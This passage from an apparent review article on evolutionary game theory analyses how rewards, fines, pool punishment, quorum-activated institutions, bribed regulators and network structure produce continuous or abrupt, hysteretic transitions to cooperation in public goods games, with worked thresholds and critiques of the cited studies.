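As I grows past c/n, the stable mixture familiar from rewards alone rises from x = 0, while the tipping fraction familiar from fines alone falls from x = 1. They meet at x = 1/2 and vanish when

I = c/(2 − 2^(1−n)).

For n = 5 and c = 1, the denominator is 1.9375 and the threshold is 0.516. As the budget I increases, cooperation rises smoothly from 0 at I = 0.2 to one half at I = 0.516, then jumps to 1. If the budget later falls, full cooperation persists down to I = 0.2 and then drops to 0.

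No other way of dividing the budget can bring a population of defectors to full cooperation on a budget below 0.516. The population has to pass x = 1/2, where rewards and fines are equally strong, so any division gives an incentive of 1.9375I. This is why a fixed even split has its jump at the same budget. Switching still lowers both the budget at which cooperation starts and the budget needed to maintain full cooperation from 0.33 to 0.2. The table compares the designs for n = 5 and c = 1.

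| Use of the budget | Cooperation takes hold at I = | Jump to full cooperation | Full cooperation collapses below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines, compulsory game | 1 | at 1, from 0% | 0.2 |
| Fines, players may stay out | 0.2, after a wait | at 0.2, from 0% | 0.2 |
| Half rewards, half fines, compulsory | 0.33 | at 0.52, from 50% | 0.33 |
| Rewards below 50% cooperation, fines above, compulsory | 0.2 | at 0.52, from 50% | 0.2 |

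The size of the jump depends on when the authority switches from rewards to fines. If it switches too early, at 30 per cent cooperation, the population stays at that level from I = 0.36 to I = 0.70, because rewards push cooperation up to the switching point and fines let it slip back. At I = 0.70, cooperation jumps to 100 per cent. If the authority switches too late, at 70 per cent, full cooperation also requires I = 0.70, but cooperation first rises smoothly to 70 per cent, so the jump is smaller. Switching 20 percentage points above or below the midpoint raises the necessary budget by more than a third.

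*First carrot, then stick* has lower numbers than those above because its main model is the self-returning game, where the net cost of cooperating is 0.6 with n = 5, r = 2 and c = 1. The same formula then gives a jump at 0.31, compared with 0.6 for fines alone.

The paper also finds that converting a population of defectors, starting from a single cooperator, costs least under the switching policy, while fines cost about as much as rewards or slightly more. Restoring full cooperation after one player defects costs 1,000 to 100,000 times as much with rewards as with fines or the switching policy. An authority that pays rewards pays in every group, whereas one that fines spends money only in the defector's group. In a population of 10,000 divided into groups of five, that is one group in 2,000, so the ratio grows with population size. These figures count only money spent on incentives, not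 the cost of maintaining the capacity to spend nI on any group, which an authority needs even if it rarely fines anyone.

Switching did even better in simulations on a grid of 10,000 players, where each person plays with four neighbours and the authority reacts to the cooperation level in each neighbourhood. At r = 2 and I = 0.22, a single cooperator among defectors could spread cooperation to the whole grid, while the same budget would leave cooperation at about 31 per cent in a well-mixed population. Rewards alone at 0.22 produced scattered clusters of cooperators among defectors, but never full cooperation. The same clusters formed first under the switching policy, but the authority switched to fines where cooperators became a local majority, and the clusters then merged and grew. Fines alone did worse on the grid than in a well-mixed population, because a lone cooperator could start a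 spread at fewer combinations of r and I. Switching near 50 per cent again worked best, and an authority with local information did better than one that knew only the population average.

### When enforcement follows cooperation with a delay

The switching authority reacts at once, so x alone still determines what happens next. A system with one variable cannot oscillate, because x would have to pass through the same value while rising and while falling, and the equation allows only one direction at each value. Oscillation requires a second variable that changes at its own pace. Recent models add one by letting the strength of enforcement evolve.

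Ke, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Punishment in Social Dilemmas*, use a game between two players. Mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection 0. Defecting against a cooperator pays T, and cooperating against a defector pays S. Enforcement of strength E, between 0 and 1, takes ET away from a defector who exploits a cooperator, and a share η of that amount goes to the victim. In their central example T = 2 and S = −0.6, so the advantage of cooperating is

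x(2E − 1) + (1 − x)(2ηE − 0.6).

Enforcement changes according to

dE/dt = E(1 − E)(1 − x − θx),

where θ measures how strongly cooperators relax enforcement. With θ = 1, it strengthens whenever fewer than half the players cooperate and weakens whenever more than half do.

The result depends on how the game behaves at fixed E, where full cooperation is stable if E exceeds 0.5 and full defection is unstable if E exceeds 0.3/η. At η = 0.4 the second threshold is 0.75, so both states are stable between 0.5 and 0.75, and the game has the same kind of hysteresis loop as the shared fine. At η = 0.8 the second threshold is 0.375, and cooperation rises continuously as E goes from 0.375 to 0.5. At η = 0.6 the two thresholds coincide and the game has a neutral step.

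| Share of the penalty paid to the victim, η | Enforcement held fixed | Enforcement that responds to cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Full defection is stable at every E | Full defection under maximum enforcement |
| 0.4 | Bistable from E = 0.5 to 0.75 | Growing swings between low and high cooperation |
| 0.6 | Neutral step at E = 0.5 | Cycles whose size depends on the starting point |
| 0.8 | Continuous rise from E = 0.375 to 0.5 | Settles at 50% cooperation and E = 0.44 |

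At η = 0.4, the oscillations repeatedly trace the hysteresis loop. While defectors dominate, enforcement grows until E passes 0.75, and cooperation takes off. Once cooperators are a majority, enforcement relaxes, but cooperation survives until E drops below 0.5. Cooperation then collapses, and enforcement starts to grow again. The authority never holds E in the range where full cooperation would last, because it relaxes enforcement when cooperation is high. At η = 0.8, there is no hysteresis loop. Extra cooperators reduce the advantage of cooperating, so the population returns to its mixture of cooperators and defectors after a disturbance, and the oscillation dies out.

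The equations of Ke and colleagues have no limit cycle at η = 0.4, although they describe the behaviour there as one. A limit cycle is a loop of fixed size that the system approaches and then repeats. Dividing both rates of change by x(1 − x)E(1 − E)(η + (1 − η)x) gives a flow that expands everywhere when η is below 0.6 and contracts everywhere when it is above. A closed loop needs a balance of expansion and contraction inside it, so one can exist only at exactly 0.6. At 0.4 each swing is therefore larger than the last, and the population spends longer and longer near full defection and full cooperation. In a real population, players who occasionally experiment would probably keep the swings from growing without limit.

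A jump to full cooperation remains possible in this model if T is below 1, because cooperating is then the best reply to a cooperator even without enforcement. With T = 0.9, S = −0.6 and η = 0.2, the population ends either in full cooperation without enforcement or in full defection under maximum enforcement. Once η rises past 0.67, full defection is no longer stable and every mixed population moves to full cooperation. Reducing η afterwards does not reverse the jump, because full cooperation is stable without enforcement.

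### Crackdowns and rebounds

Liu, Li and Hua (2026), in *Tripartite System Dynamics of Cooperation Ecological Resources and Adaptive Regulation*, add a shared resource, such as a fishery, whose level q runs from 0 (depleted) to 1 (abundant). Cooperators harvest sparingly and defectors overexploit. Regulation of intensity g penalises defectors and also helps the resource to recover. The regulator has two targets, one for cooperation and one for the resource, and tightens when the population falls short of them. In their oscillating example, the equations are

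dg/dt = 0.5g(1 − g)[3(0.9 − q) + (0.2 − x) − 0.2g],

dq/dt = 0.05q(1 − q)[0.8x − (1 − x) + 0.5g],

and the advantage of cooperating is (1 − 2q)(0.8x + 0.4(1 − x)) + 0.6g + 0.5x. The first term is positive when the resource is scarce and negative when it is abundant, because people have more to gain from overuse when there is more to take. The last term is pressure from other cooperators.

When the resource is depleted and no one cooperates, the regulator tightens quickly. Cooperation becomes advantageous and spreads, and the resource slowly recovers. Once the resource is abundant and nearly everyone cooperates, the regulator has met its targets and withdraws. The advantage of cooperating is then −0.8 + 0.5 = −0.3, so defectors return, the resource declines and the regulator has to intervene again. Liu and colleagues call this a "crackdown-rebound" trap. They argue only briefly that the cycle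 is stable, but their simulations show the same sequence.

The calculation also shows that the cycle could end if peer pressure were stronger than 0.8, because cooperation would then survive after the regulator withdrew. In another example, peer pressure is 3, the gain from defecting is 1.5 when nobody cooperates, and the maximum penalty is only 0.1. Two outcomes are then stable, and which one the system reaches depends on where it starts. In one, everyone cooperates, the resource is abundant and there is no regulation. In the other, everyone defects under maximum regulation, which restores the resource directly but cannot change behaviour. With other values, including weaker peer pressure, full cooperation coexists with a state in which half the players cooperate, regulation runs at half strength and the resource stands at 0.8.

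A regulator can also hold such a system steady. With a cooperation target of 0.7, a resource target of 0.8, weaker penalties and a higher cost of intervention for the regulator, the model settles at x = 0.5, g = 0.5 and q = 0.6, which misses both targets.

### Protection that needs a quorum

Some institutions do nothing until enough people support them. *Bifurcation and Multistability in a Collective-Risk Public Goods Game with Quorum-Activated Protection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a public goods game with r = 2.3 and c = 1, played in groups of five. Each group risks a collective failure that reduces every member's payoff by 4. With d defectors, the probability of failure is 1 − e^(−1.4d), which is 75 per cent with one defector and 94 per cent with two. Players can cooperate, defect or become protective cooperators, who contribute to the public good and put another 0.4 into a protection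 scheme. If at least two members of the group are protective cooperators, the probability of failure falls by a fraction ω for everyone, including defectors.

The feedback switches on or off depending on the number of supporters in each group. A protective cooperator earns more than an ordinary one only if the loss it prevents by completing the quorum exceeds 0.4. This is unlikely when supporters are rare, because the quorum fails anyway, and when they are common, because it succeeds anyway.

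The control parameter is ω, the effectiveness of protection. Below ω = 0.525, only full defection and full cooperation are stable. At 0.525 a third stable state appears, with 27 per cent protective cooperators and 73 per cent defectors, alongside an unstable equilibrium that separates it from full defection. The share of protective cooperators in this state reaches 45 per cent at ω = 0.7 and 50 per cent at ω = 0.9. Another pair of equilibria appears at ω = 0.288, but both are unstable, so they change which starting points lead to each stable state without adding a new one.

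Raising ω from 0 to 1 therefore has no effect on a population of defectors. A lone supporter cannot reach the quorum, and a group with four defectors has a 99.6 per cent chance of failing whatever the fifth member does. If a society already has the scheme and the effectiveness of protection falls below 0.525, the mixed state disappears and the population moves to full defection. Restoring ω does not reverse this, so the population jumps only towards defection.

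Stricter quorums make the mixed state harder to sustain. It requires ω of at least 0.66 if three of the five members must take part and 0.83 if four must. At ω = 0.7, the system approaches the mixed state without oscillating, even though the model has two independent variables. Protection switches on as soon as a group has enough supporters, so there is no delay to carry the system past its equilibrium.

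### Bonuses and targets that move

An institution can change what a whole group receives instead of fining individuals. In *Dynamic incentives and environmental feedback in public goods games* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), each player on a grid belongs to five overlapping groups of five. Each group has a bonus between 0 and 1 that every member receives, including defectors. The bonus rises by δ when the number of cooperators in the group exceeds a threshold, falls by δ when the number is below it, and otherwise stays the same. Bonuses start at zero, and half the players start as cooperators.

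Without the bonus, cooperators survive only when r is at least about 3.75. With it, they survive at lower values of r. Higher thresholds help more, up to four cooperators in a group of five, but a threshold of five has no effect because no group can exceed it. Defectors in the same group also receive the bonus, but it accumulates in neighbourhoods where cooperators cluster, so cooperators collect it more often. A high threshold also keeps it away from mixed groups. Increasing δ from 0 to 0.1 raised cooperation considerably, and larger values added almost nothing. This would make sense if most bonuses end up at 0 or 1 anyway and δ mainly determines how fast they get there.

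In *Adaptive governance in collective risk social dilemmas*, Xu, Hua and colleagues (2026) change the target as well as the rewards. Their game has several stages, and a group that misses its collective target risks a shared loss. If the group meets the target, the next one is higher. If it fails, the institution increases the rewards for cooperators. A moderate increase in the target works best when the risk of loss is low, while a larger increase sustains cooperation better when the risk is high.

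The effect of the rewards also depends on the risk. At low risk, larger rewards widen the range of starting points from which the population reaches high cooperation, but at high risk they make little difference. The rewards therefore lower the tipping fraction, which is the share of cooperators that a population needs at the start, but they do not guarantee that every population reaches high cooperation.

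## Punishment paid for by the players

In many real communities, no central authority funds enforcement, so the members pay for it themselves, and each would do better to let the others pay. Models of such institutions also produce jumps, but in some of them the jump replaces one kind of contributor with another while the level of cooperation hardly changes.

### Why a shared fund tends to run dry

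A fund for fining defectors is a public good, because everyone gains from the cooperation it protects, even those who pay nothing into it. In *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons*, Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2010) analysed this problem in a well-mixed population that plays the others-only game in groups of five, with r = 3 and c = 1. Each pool-punisher pays a fee of 0.7 on top of the contribution of 1, and adds 0.7 to the fine on each defector in the group, so a defector who meets four punishers loses 2.8.

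When everyone is a punisher, a player who defects saves 1.7 but loses 2.8, so defection does not spread. A second-order free-rider saves 0.7 and loses nothing, so free-riders gradually replace the punishers. Once punishers make up less than 36 per cent of the population, the average fine is below 1, defecting yields a higher payoff than contributing, and defectors take over.

The institution can respond by fining second-order free-riders as well. If they pay the same fine as defectors, skipping the fee is advantageous only while punishers make up less than a quarter of the population. This remedy suits pool punishment because players pay in advance, so anyone can see who has not paid. Under peer punishment, a punisher and a second-order free-rider look the same as long as nobody defects.

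Fines on free-riders protect an existing fund but do not help to start one. A lone punisher among defectors pays 1.7 and gets nothing back, so full defection is stable however large the fine, which is not the case under a central fine. In a very large well-mixed population, raising the fine therefore never triggers a jump to cooperation. In a population of only punishers and defectors, punishers spread only when they already make up more than 61 per cent.

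Small populations can escape defection by chance, but only if players may stay out of the game. Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues assume that players always copy someone who earns more and very rarely try a new strategy. When everyone must play, defectors prevail in the long run, whether or not free-riders are fined. When players may stay out and earn 1 elsewhere, abstaining lets the population escape defection in the same way as under a central fine.

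Without fines on free-riders, pool-punishers dominate such a population for one seventh of the time. The population splits the rest equally among unpunished cooperation, defection and abstention. With those fines, pool-punishers eventually take over permanently. Everyone then earns 1.3, compared with 2 in a population that cooperates without a fund. Peer punishers beat pool-punishers if second-order free-riders go unpunished and lose to them otherwise.

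The escape becomes less reliable as the population grows. *Social Control and the Social Contract* (Sigmund, Hauert and colleagues, 2010) shows that an infinitely large population with voluntary participation and fines on free-riders ends with either everyone funding the pool or everyone staying out, depending on where it starts. *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods* (Sasaki, Uchida and Chen, 2015) suggests a way round this, using a matching fund that rewards contributors, including those who pay for punishment. The fund can lead a very large population from free-riding to pool punishment, and then disappears.

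### A jump in who contributes

Perc (2012), in *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders*, places punishers, second-order free-riders and defectors on a square lattice. Each player belongs to five overlapping groups of five, and contributors pay 1 into each group. In total across the five groups, a punisher also pays a fee b, a defector pays a fine F, and a second-order free-rider pays sF, with s between 0 and 1. These charges are the same everywhere on the lattice, even in neighbourhoods without punishers.

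Let T be the number of contributions in a player's five groups, including the player's own. The payoffs are

rT/5 − 5 − b for a punisher,

rT/5 − 5 − sF for a second-order free-rider,

rT/5 − F for a defector.

In the same surroundings, the payoffs of punishers and free-riders differ only because punishers pay b and free-riders pay sF, so they earn the same when F = b/s. With b = 1, the critical fine is 1 if free-riders pay the full fine (s = 1) and 2 if they pay half (s = 1/2). Perc's simulations match F = b/s exactly, because neither charge depends on a player's neighbours.

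For the same reason, this jump is a neutral step: the payoff gap between punishers and free-riders is sF − b in every mixture.

Two runs with r = 4, b = 1 and s = 0.5, one at F = 1.99 and the other at F = 2.01, show the jump. In each step, every player has on average one chance to copy a neighbour. After 100 steps the two lattices look alike. After 1,000 steps one has shifted towards free-riders and the other towards punishers. By 10,000 steps the free-riders have eliminated the punishers at F = 1.99, and the reverse has happened at F = 2.01.

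The process is slow because the payoff gap is only 0.005. At the noise level Perc uses, K = 0.5, a punisher at F = 1.99 copies an otherwise identical free-rider with probability 0.5025, and the free-rider copies the punisher with probability 0.4975. The runs would take far longer if F were even closer to the threshold.

Defectors survive in both runs, in nearly equal numbers. Compared with a defector, a punisher has an extra cost of 5 + b − F and a free-rider has an extra cost of 5 + sF − F, before counting the return on their own contributions. At F = 2 both costs are 4, or 0.8 per group, compared with 1 per group for a contributor in the game without punishment. Dividing all payoffs by 0.8 makes competition with defectors equivalent to the game without punishment at r = 5, with slightly more noise.

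That value lies between the two benchmarks for a lattice without punishment, r = 3.74 and r = 5.49, so contributors and defectors coexist on both sides of the jump. The equivalent r rises only from 4.99 at F = 1.99 to 5.01 at F = 2.01, so the share of contributors changes very little.

Punishers can also rise from a population of defectors, but only gradually. For example, r = 3.4 is too low for cooperation without punishment. If free-riders pay the full fine (s = 1) at this r, then by the same rescaling punishers should first survive at a fine of about 1.45 and become steadily more common as the fine rises. Perc classifies this transition as continuous. The phrase "outbreak of sustainability" in the paper's abstract is easy to misread as a jump from defection to full cooperation.

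### Whether the pool can pay

Sustainability in that phrase refers to money. Perc defines the balance of the pool per player as

Σ = bp − F(sq + d),

where p, q and d are the shares of punishers, free-riders and defectors. The formula assumes that imposing a fine costs the pool as much as it costs the offender. Punishment is fully sustainable if Σ is zero or positive. It is conditionally sustainable if punishers survive but Σ is negative, in which case the institution would need loans or some other outside support.

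The balance Σ jumps at the critical fine. Below it there are no punishers, so the pool has no income and Σ is negative. Above it, punishers replace the free-riders and every contributor pays the fee. If the jump is at F = 2 and a fifth of the players defect on both sides of it, Σ rises from −1.2 to 0.4.

Perc reports that defectors can occupy up to half the lattice while the pool stays in balance. Without free-riders, the formula gives a limit of b/(b + F), which approaches one half only if the fine is barely larger than the fee. The limit is one third when b = 1 and F = 2. A small share of free-riders rules out full sustainability because, on this lattice, free-riders survive only where they have eliminated the punishers.

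However, the pool's balance does not affect the game. Defectors still pay the full fine when the pool is empty, and even when no punishers are left. At F = 1.99 and s = 0.5, the free-riders benefit from fines that nobody funds.

If the fines stopped when the last punisher disappeared, cooperation itself should jump. At r = 3.4, with a fine just below 2, free-riders would eliminate the punishers, the fines would end, and defectors would take over because r is below 3.74. With a fine just above 2, punishers would survive and keep the fines in place. Perc acknowledges that the discontinuity depends on the simplifying assumption that fines are unconditional.

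Under these payoffs, punishers out-earn free-riders in any population once F exceeds b/s, so the fine on free-riders solves the second-order free-rider problem. The paper credits the lattice with solving it, but the lattice instead allows contributors and defectors to coexist.

### When free-riders pay no fine

*Phase diagrams for the spatial public goods game with pool-punishment* (Szolnoki, Szabó and Perc, 2011) describes an earlier lattice model in which second-order free-riders pay neither a punishment fee nor a fine, and defectors pay a fine only in groups with at least one punisher. Punishers pay the fee in each of their five groups, so a fee of 0.1 costs them 0.5 in total. Second-order free-riders always do better than punishers in direct contact. Punishers can still survive because the two strategies often meet defectors separately, and whichever does better against defectors gains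 territory.

The outcome depends on the factor r, the fee and the fine:

| r | Fee per group | What happens as the fine rises |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | Defectors only, then punishers and defectors, then punishers only, then all three strategies; every change is continuous |
| 2 | Above 0.212 | Defectors only, then a jump to punishers only, then a jump to all three strategies |
| 3.8 | 0.05 | Free-riders and defectors, then a jump to punishers and defectors, then all three strategies |

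The jump at r = 3.8 resembles Perc's, since punishers replace free-riders while defectors remain. At r = 2 with an expensive fund, the population jumps from no cooperation to full cooperation, even though a lone punisher among defectors still loses. A block of punishers grows if those on its edge earn more than the defectors next to them, and the border reverses direction at the critical fine.

The geometry of the lattice explains how the critical fine depends on the fee. On a straight border, a defector has a punisher in four of their five groups and pays the fine four times, while a punisher pays the fee five times. Each increase of 0.1 in the fee therefore raises the critical fine by about 0.125. Szolnoki and colleagues found the same 4-to-5 ratio at low noise.

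Beyond a certain point, a larger fine weakens the punishers because it reduces the number of defectors, who limit the spread of free-riders. The three strategies then invade one another in a cycle on the lattice, with free-riders replacing punishers, punishers replacing defectors, and defectors replacing free-riders. At r = 2 with an expensive fund, raising the fine too far abruptly ends full cooperation. At r = 3.5 and a fee of 0.4, the whole population can also end up as either defectors or punishers, depending on chance, for a range of fines just below 1.30.

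Simulations on small lattices can end in the wrong state. With r = 2, a fee of 0.1 and a fine of 0.79, a random start on a lattice of 390 by 390 players ended in full cooperation after 1,000 steps, but a start with large blocks of each strategy ended with all three strategies coexisting. When Szolnoki and colleagues let the two final states compete, the three-strategy mixture won. A random start gave the correct result only on lattices of more than 1,500 by 1,500 players.

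Two related models contain jumps of both kinds. *Competition of individual and institutional punishments in spatial public goods games* (2011) adds peer punishers to the lattice, and pool-punishers die out in most cases. At r = 3.5, raising the fine turns full defection into a population of peer punishers in one jump if the cost of punishing is above about 0.19. At lower costs, defectors and peer punishers coexist over a range of fines. In this model and in the pool-punishment model at r = 2, the jump to full cooperation occurs only when the cost of punishing is high.

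*Effectiveness of conditional punishment for the evolution of public cooperation* (2013) studies peer punishers who punish more when more of their neighbours punish. At a punishment cost of 0.3, a rising fine first replaces free-riders with these conditional punishers, then replaces the conditional punishers with punishers who always impose the same fine. Both changes are jumps. Defectors survive both and disappear only at higher fines, in a continuous transition.

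### Institutions that need a minimum number of funders

A police force or court needs more than one or two people to pay for it. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2024), in *Revisiting institutional punishment in the N-person prisoner's dilemma*, included this requirement in a well-mixed model with large groups. In their main example, groups of 50 play the others-only game with c = 1, and the institution operates only if at least 10 members fund it. If there are 10 or fewer funders, each pays b = 1.5. If there are more, they split a total of 15 equally, so 20 funders pay 0.75 each. When the institution operates, defectors pay F = 3 and second-order free-riders pay sF, with s = 0.2.

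When everyone funds the institution, the fee falls to 0.3 each. This state is stable if sF exceeds 0.3, so that free-riding is unprofitable, and if F exceeds 1.3, so that defecting is unprofitable. With s = 0.2, the fine F must therefore exceed 1.5. If the funders did not share the cost, each would pay 1.5 and the fine would have to exceed 7.5.

Full defection is stable at every fine and fee because a lone funder cannot reach the quorum. Changing the fine can therefore cause a collapse of cooperation but not a jump to it. If the fine F drops below 1.5, free-riders displace the funders until the institution fails, and defectors then take over. Raising the fine again does not restore the institution.

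Where both states are stable, the outcome depends on the starting share of punishers. Against free-riders alone, punishers need half the population, because below that each punisher's share of the cost is more than 0.6, the fine on a free-rider. Against defectors alone, they need about 20 per cent in very large groups, which equals the quorum, and 24 per cent in groups of 10 with a quorum of two.

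Whether larger groups make it easier or harder for punishers to spread depends on the fee. When the fee is high, punishers must make up a larger share of the population if groups are small, because by chance some groups have too few punishers to meet the quorum. When the fee is below 0.5, punishers can spread even if their share of the population is below the quorum, because some groups still have enough of them by chance. This happens less often in larger groups, so the required share rises with group size.

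Replacing defectors with free-riders can make the institution fail. When punishers start at 25 per cent of the population, they take over if free-riders start at 10 per cent, but everyone ends up defecting if free-riders start at 30 per cent. At the start, the quorum is met in about four groups in five. On average, free-riders then lose about 1.5 in contributions and fines, punishers about 2.2 in contributions and fees, and defectors about 2.5 in fines. Punishers spread only if they earn more than the population average, and a large number of free-riders raises that average above what punishers earn.

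With s = 0.05, the equations predict that the fine on free-riders is too small to stop them from displacing the punishers, and that the free-riders then lose to defectors. In a finite population, however, punishers may by chance eliminate the last defectors before free-riders take over. This is almost certain in simulations that start with half the population as punishers, if free-riders are rare enough at first (about 4.5 per cent in a population of 20,000). Free-riders then replace the punishers, leaving full cooperation that a single defector can destroy.

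Ishikawa and Fontanari doubt that placing players on a lattice would remove the dependence on the starting point. Enough punishers would have to share a neighbourhood to form a quorum, which is extremely unlikely from a random start when groups are large.

### Enforcers who take bribes

Players who pay for enforcement also depend on the enforcers doing their job. *Supervised tax compliance and evasion from a spatial evolutionary game perspective* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) models citizens on one lattice and regulators on another, with one regulator for each group of five citizens. Each citizen either pays a tax of 1 or evades it. A fair regulator fines each evader α, while a corrupt one takes a bribe of αβ instead, where β is between 0 and 1. Citizens and regulators copy neighbours who earn more.

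Every regulator earns a fee m for each taxpayer in the group. A corrupt regulator also earns β for each evader and pays γ to hide the corruption. The fee nominally comes out of taxes, but it is not deducted from citizens' payoffs. The model therefore leaves out second-order free-riding among citizens and focuses on whether regulators enforce the rules.

With β = 0.3 and m = γ = 0.1, everyone evades and every regulator is corrupt at low r. Taxpayers first appear at r = 2.37 when the fine is 1.1, at 2.25 when it is 1.2 and at 1.75 when it is 1.6. With the largest fine, everyone pays and all regulators are fair by r = 2.

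Bribes account for much of this, because a bribe acts as a smaller fine on evaders. At α = 1.2 the bribe is 0.36 per group, which cuts the extra cost of paying tax from 1 to 0.64. If all regulators were corrupt, taxpayers should survive above about r = 0.64 × 3.74 ≈ 2.4, close to the 2.25 in the simulations. The comparison is rough because the benchmark of 3.74 comes from runs with more noise.

The size of the bribe has a non-monotonic effect on compliance. At α = 1.2, compliance is complete when β is below 0.06, because bribes are too small to make corruption worthwhile. The value of r needed for full compliance peaks at β = 0.45. Above β = 0.75, everyone pays even at low r, because an evader would pay 0.9 or more per group in bribes and save almost nothing.

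Li, Ling and colleagues describe the change from evasion to compliance as a rapid phase transition. They ran the model on 50 by 50 lattices for 3,000 steps and averaged ten runs, but did not test whether the change is discontinuous. At α = 1.6 the change spans about 0.25 in r, so the curves are compatible with a steep continuous transition.

The payoffs contain the feedback that produces bistable jumps. Fair regulators make evasion unprofitable, and when everyone pays tax, corruption brings in no bribes but still costs γ. In a well-mixed population with α = 1.2, β = 0.3 and γ = 0.1, full compliance under fair regulators would be stable at every r above 1, and full evasion under corrupt ones up to r = 3.2. Every simulation, on both lattices, started from a random half-and-half mixture, so the published curves cannot show whether the lattice version also has two stable states.

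## Effects of networks, group structure and learning rules

When people interact mainly with their neighbours, cooperation can be common in one place and absent in another. The average level of cooperation then no longer determines what happens next, and the thresholds of the shared fine (0.2 and 1 in groups of five) no longer determine where a jump occurs.

### Clusters and moving boundaries

Suppose that players move at random on a plane and form groups with those nearby. The level of cooperation in each place follows the replicator equation, and the players' movement mixes neighbouring places. If the fine I lies in the bistable range, a region of full cooperation can border a region of full defection. Both regions are stable inside, so cooperation changes only at the boundary.

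A standard result for such systems gives the direction in which a straight boundary moves. Cooperators advance if the growth rate dx/dt from the replicator equation, integrated over all x from 0 to 1, is positive. For the others-only game with a shared fine, the integral is

In/(2(n + 2)) − c/6,

which is positive when I exceeds c(n + 2)/(3n). With n = 5 and c = 1, this threshold is 0.47. Where the two regions meet, defectors gain ground below 0.47 and cooperators gain ground above it.

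A small cluster of cooperators can still die out at fines above 0.47 because its edge is curved, so players on the edge have more defectors than cooperators around them. In the smallest version of the game, with n = 2 and c = 1, the speed of a straight boundary can be calculated exactly. This game is bistable for I between 0.5 and 1, and the boundary reverses direction at I = 0.67. If players wander about 1.4 units in any given direction per unit of time, a round cluster needs a radius of about 29 units to grow at I = 0.68 but only about 12 at I = 0.7, which is about a sixth of the area. Just above the threshold, clusters that form by chance are almost never large enough to grow.

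On the plane, cooperation can spread once a cluster of cooperators reaches a fixed critical size, even if cooperators are below the tipping fraction in the whole population. A larger population has more places where such a cluster can form. If players occasionally change strategy at random, a large population should therefore, given enough time, jump near I = 0.47 whether the fine is rising or falling. Hysteresis will still occur if an authority changes the fine faster than critical clusters form.

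On a lattice, the direction in which the boundary between cooperators and defectors moves also depends on how players copy each other. Lee, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Discontinuous Wealth-Gradient Transition Driving Cooperation*, study players in a row, where cooperating costs c per neighbour and gives that neighbour 1. In a well-mixed population, defection wins at any positive c. In the row, each player adopts the strategy of one of the two adjacent players, more often the one who earns more. The last cooperator at the boundary has a cooperating neighbour who earns 2(1 − c) and a defecting neighbour who earns 1. If c is below 1/2, the cooperating neighbour earns more, so on average the boundary does not move toward the cooperators.

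If the payoffs and the row stayed the same but players copied by the Fermi rule, the cooperator would compare its payoff directly with that of the neighboring defector. The cooperator earns 1 − 2c and the defector earns 1, so defectors advance at any positive c.

Lee and colleagues then scale each payoff by the wealth of the poorer of the two players. Players deep inside a cooperative region grow rich, while those among defectors stay poor. For cooperators to advance, each player near the boundary must be more than 1/(2(1 − c)) times as rich as the next player towards the defectors, which is 1.56 times at c = 0.68.

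In simulations at that cost, the cooperative region first shrinks. Its boundary then slows and stays in one area long enough for the cooperators there to accumulate wealth. Once the difference in wealth passes the required ratio, the boundary reverses and cooperation takes over the entire row of 4,000 players. This happens only below c ≈ 0.695, because above that value the boundary retreats too fast for wealth to build up behind it. Small populations often reach full defection before the reversal can begin, and a short run would record only the decline.

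### A jump from group payoffs alone

Cooperation can jump abruptly without fines or rewards. In *Explosive Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Higher-Order Networks*, Civilini, Sadekar and colleagues (2024) mix two-player and three-player games on a random hypergraph and use the share q of three-player games as the control parameter.

In the two-player game, mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection 0. A defector who meets a cooperator earns 1.1, and the cooperator gets −0.1. Defecting is therefore better by 0.1 whatever the other player does. The three-player game has the same payoffs when the other two players act alike. When one of them cooperates and the other defects, however, cooperating pays 0.5 more than defecting. In a well-mixed population where a share x cooperates, the advantage of cooperating is

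1.2qx(1 − x) − 0.1.

The advantage peaks at x = 0.5, where mixed groups are most common, and equals 0.3q − 0.1 there. It is therefore negative at every x when q is below one third. At q = 1/3, a stable mixture and a tipping fraction appear together at 50 per cent cooperation, and they move apart as q increases. The stable mixture is at 57 per cent cooperation for q = 0.34, 79 per cent for q = 0.5 and 91 per cent for q = 1. Over the same values of q, the tipping fraction falls from 43 to 21 to 9 per cent.

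The simulations agree closely with this calculation. Civilini and colleagues simulated up to 1,500 players with an average of 20 games each, and extrapolated a threshold of 0.334 ± 0.005 for an infinite population. On regular lattices with the same mixture of games, they found a cooperative state but no bistability.

They call the transition explosive, but raising q does not make a population of defectors cooperate. A lone cooperator always loses 0.1, so full defection is stable at every q, and a population ends up cooperating only if its initial fraction of cooperators is above the tipping point. The abrupt change occurs when q is lowered, with cooperation falling from 50 per cent to zero as q drops below one third.

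The threshold also depends more on the payoffs than on the number of players in a group. If the bonus for cooperating in a mixed group were 1 instead of 0.5, the threshold would fall to 0.18. If cooperating in a mixed group cost 0.1, as it does everywhere else in the game, defection would win at every q.

In *Higher-order evolutionary dynamics with game transitions*, Chen, Wu and Guan (2025) let the game change over time in a similar mixture of pairs and larger groups. They again found bistability, between full defection and either full cooperation or a mixture of cooperators and defectors. More group games could help cooperation emerge, but could also help defectors invade a cooperative population.

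### Pairs and triples with opposite returns

A public goods game can also have a bistable jump without an institution, provided that contributions differ in value. Suppose that the first contribution to a group adds b, the second δb, the third δ²b and so on, and that the group shares the total equally. With r = b/c and groups of ℓ players in a well-mixed population, the advantage of cooperating, in units of c, is

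(r/ℓ)(1 + (δ − 1)x)^(ℓ−1) − 1.

If δ is below 1, each contribution is worth less than the one before it, and cooperation rises continuously with r. If δ is above 1, the advantage of cooperating grows as cooperation spreads, and the population is bistable and jumps between states, as it does under a shared fine. In groups of three with δ = 1.5, full defection is stable below r = 3 and full cooperation is stable above r = 1.33.

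With network structure, there is a single threshold within this range for evolution to favour cooperation. According to *Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks* (2026), if every player belongs to a very large number of three-player groups, the threshold is 18/(δ² + 2δ + 3), or 2.18 at δ = 1.5. At δ = 1 the threshold is 3, the same as in a well-mixed population.

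*Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games* combines pairs and triples with different values of δ. If both values are below 1 or both are above 1, the mixture behaves like a game with a single group size. If one is below 1 and the other is above 1, the population can have two mixed equilibria, one stable and one unstable, and the transition can be partly continuous and partly abrupt.

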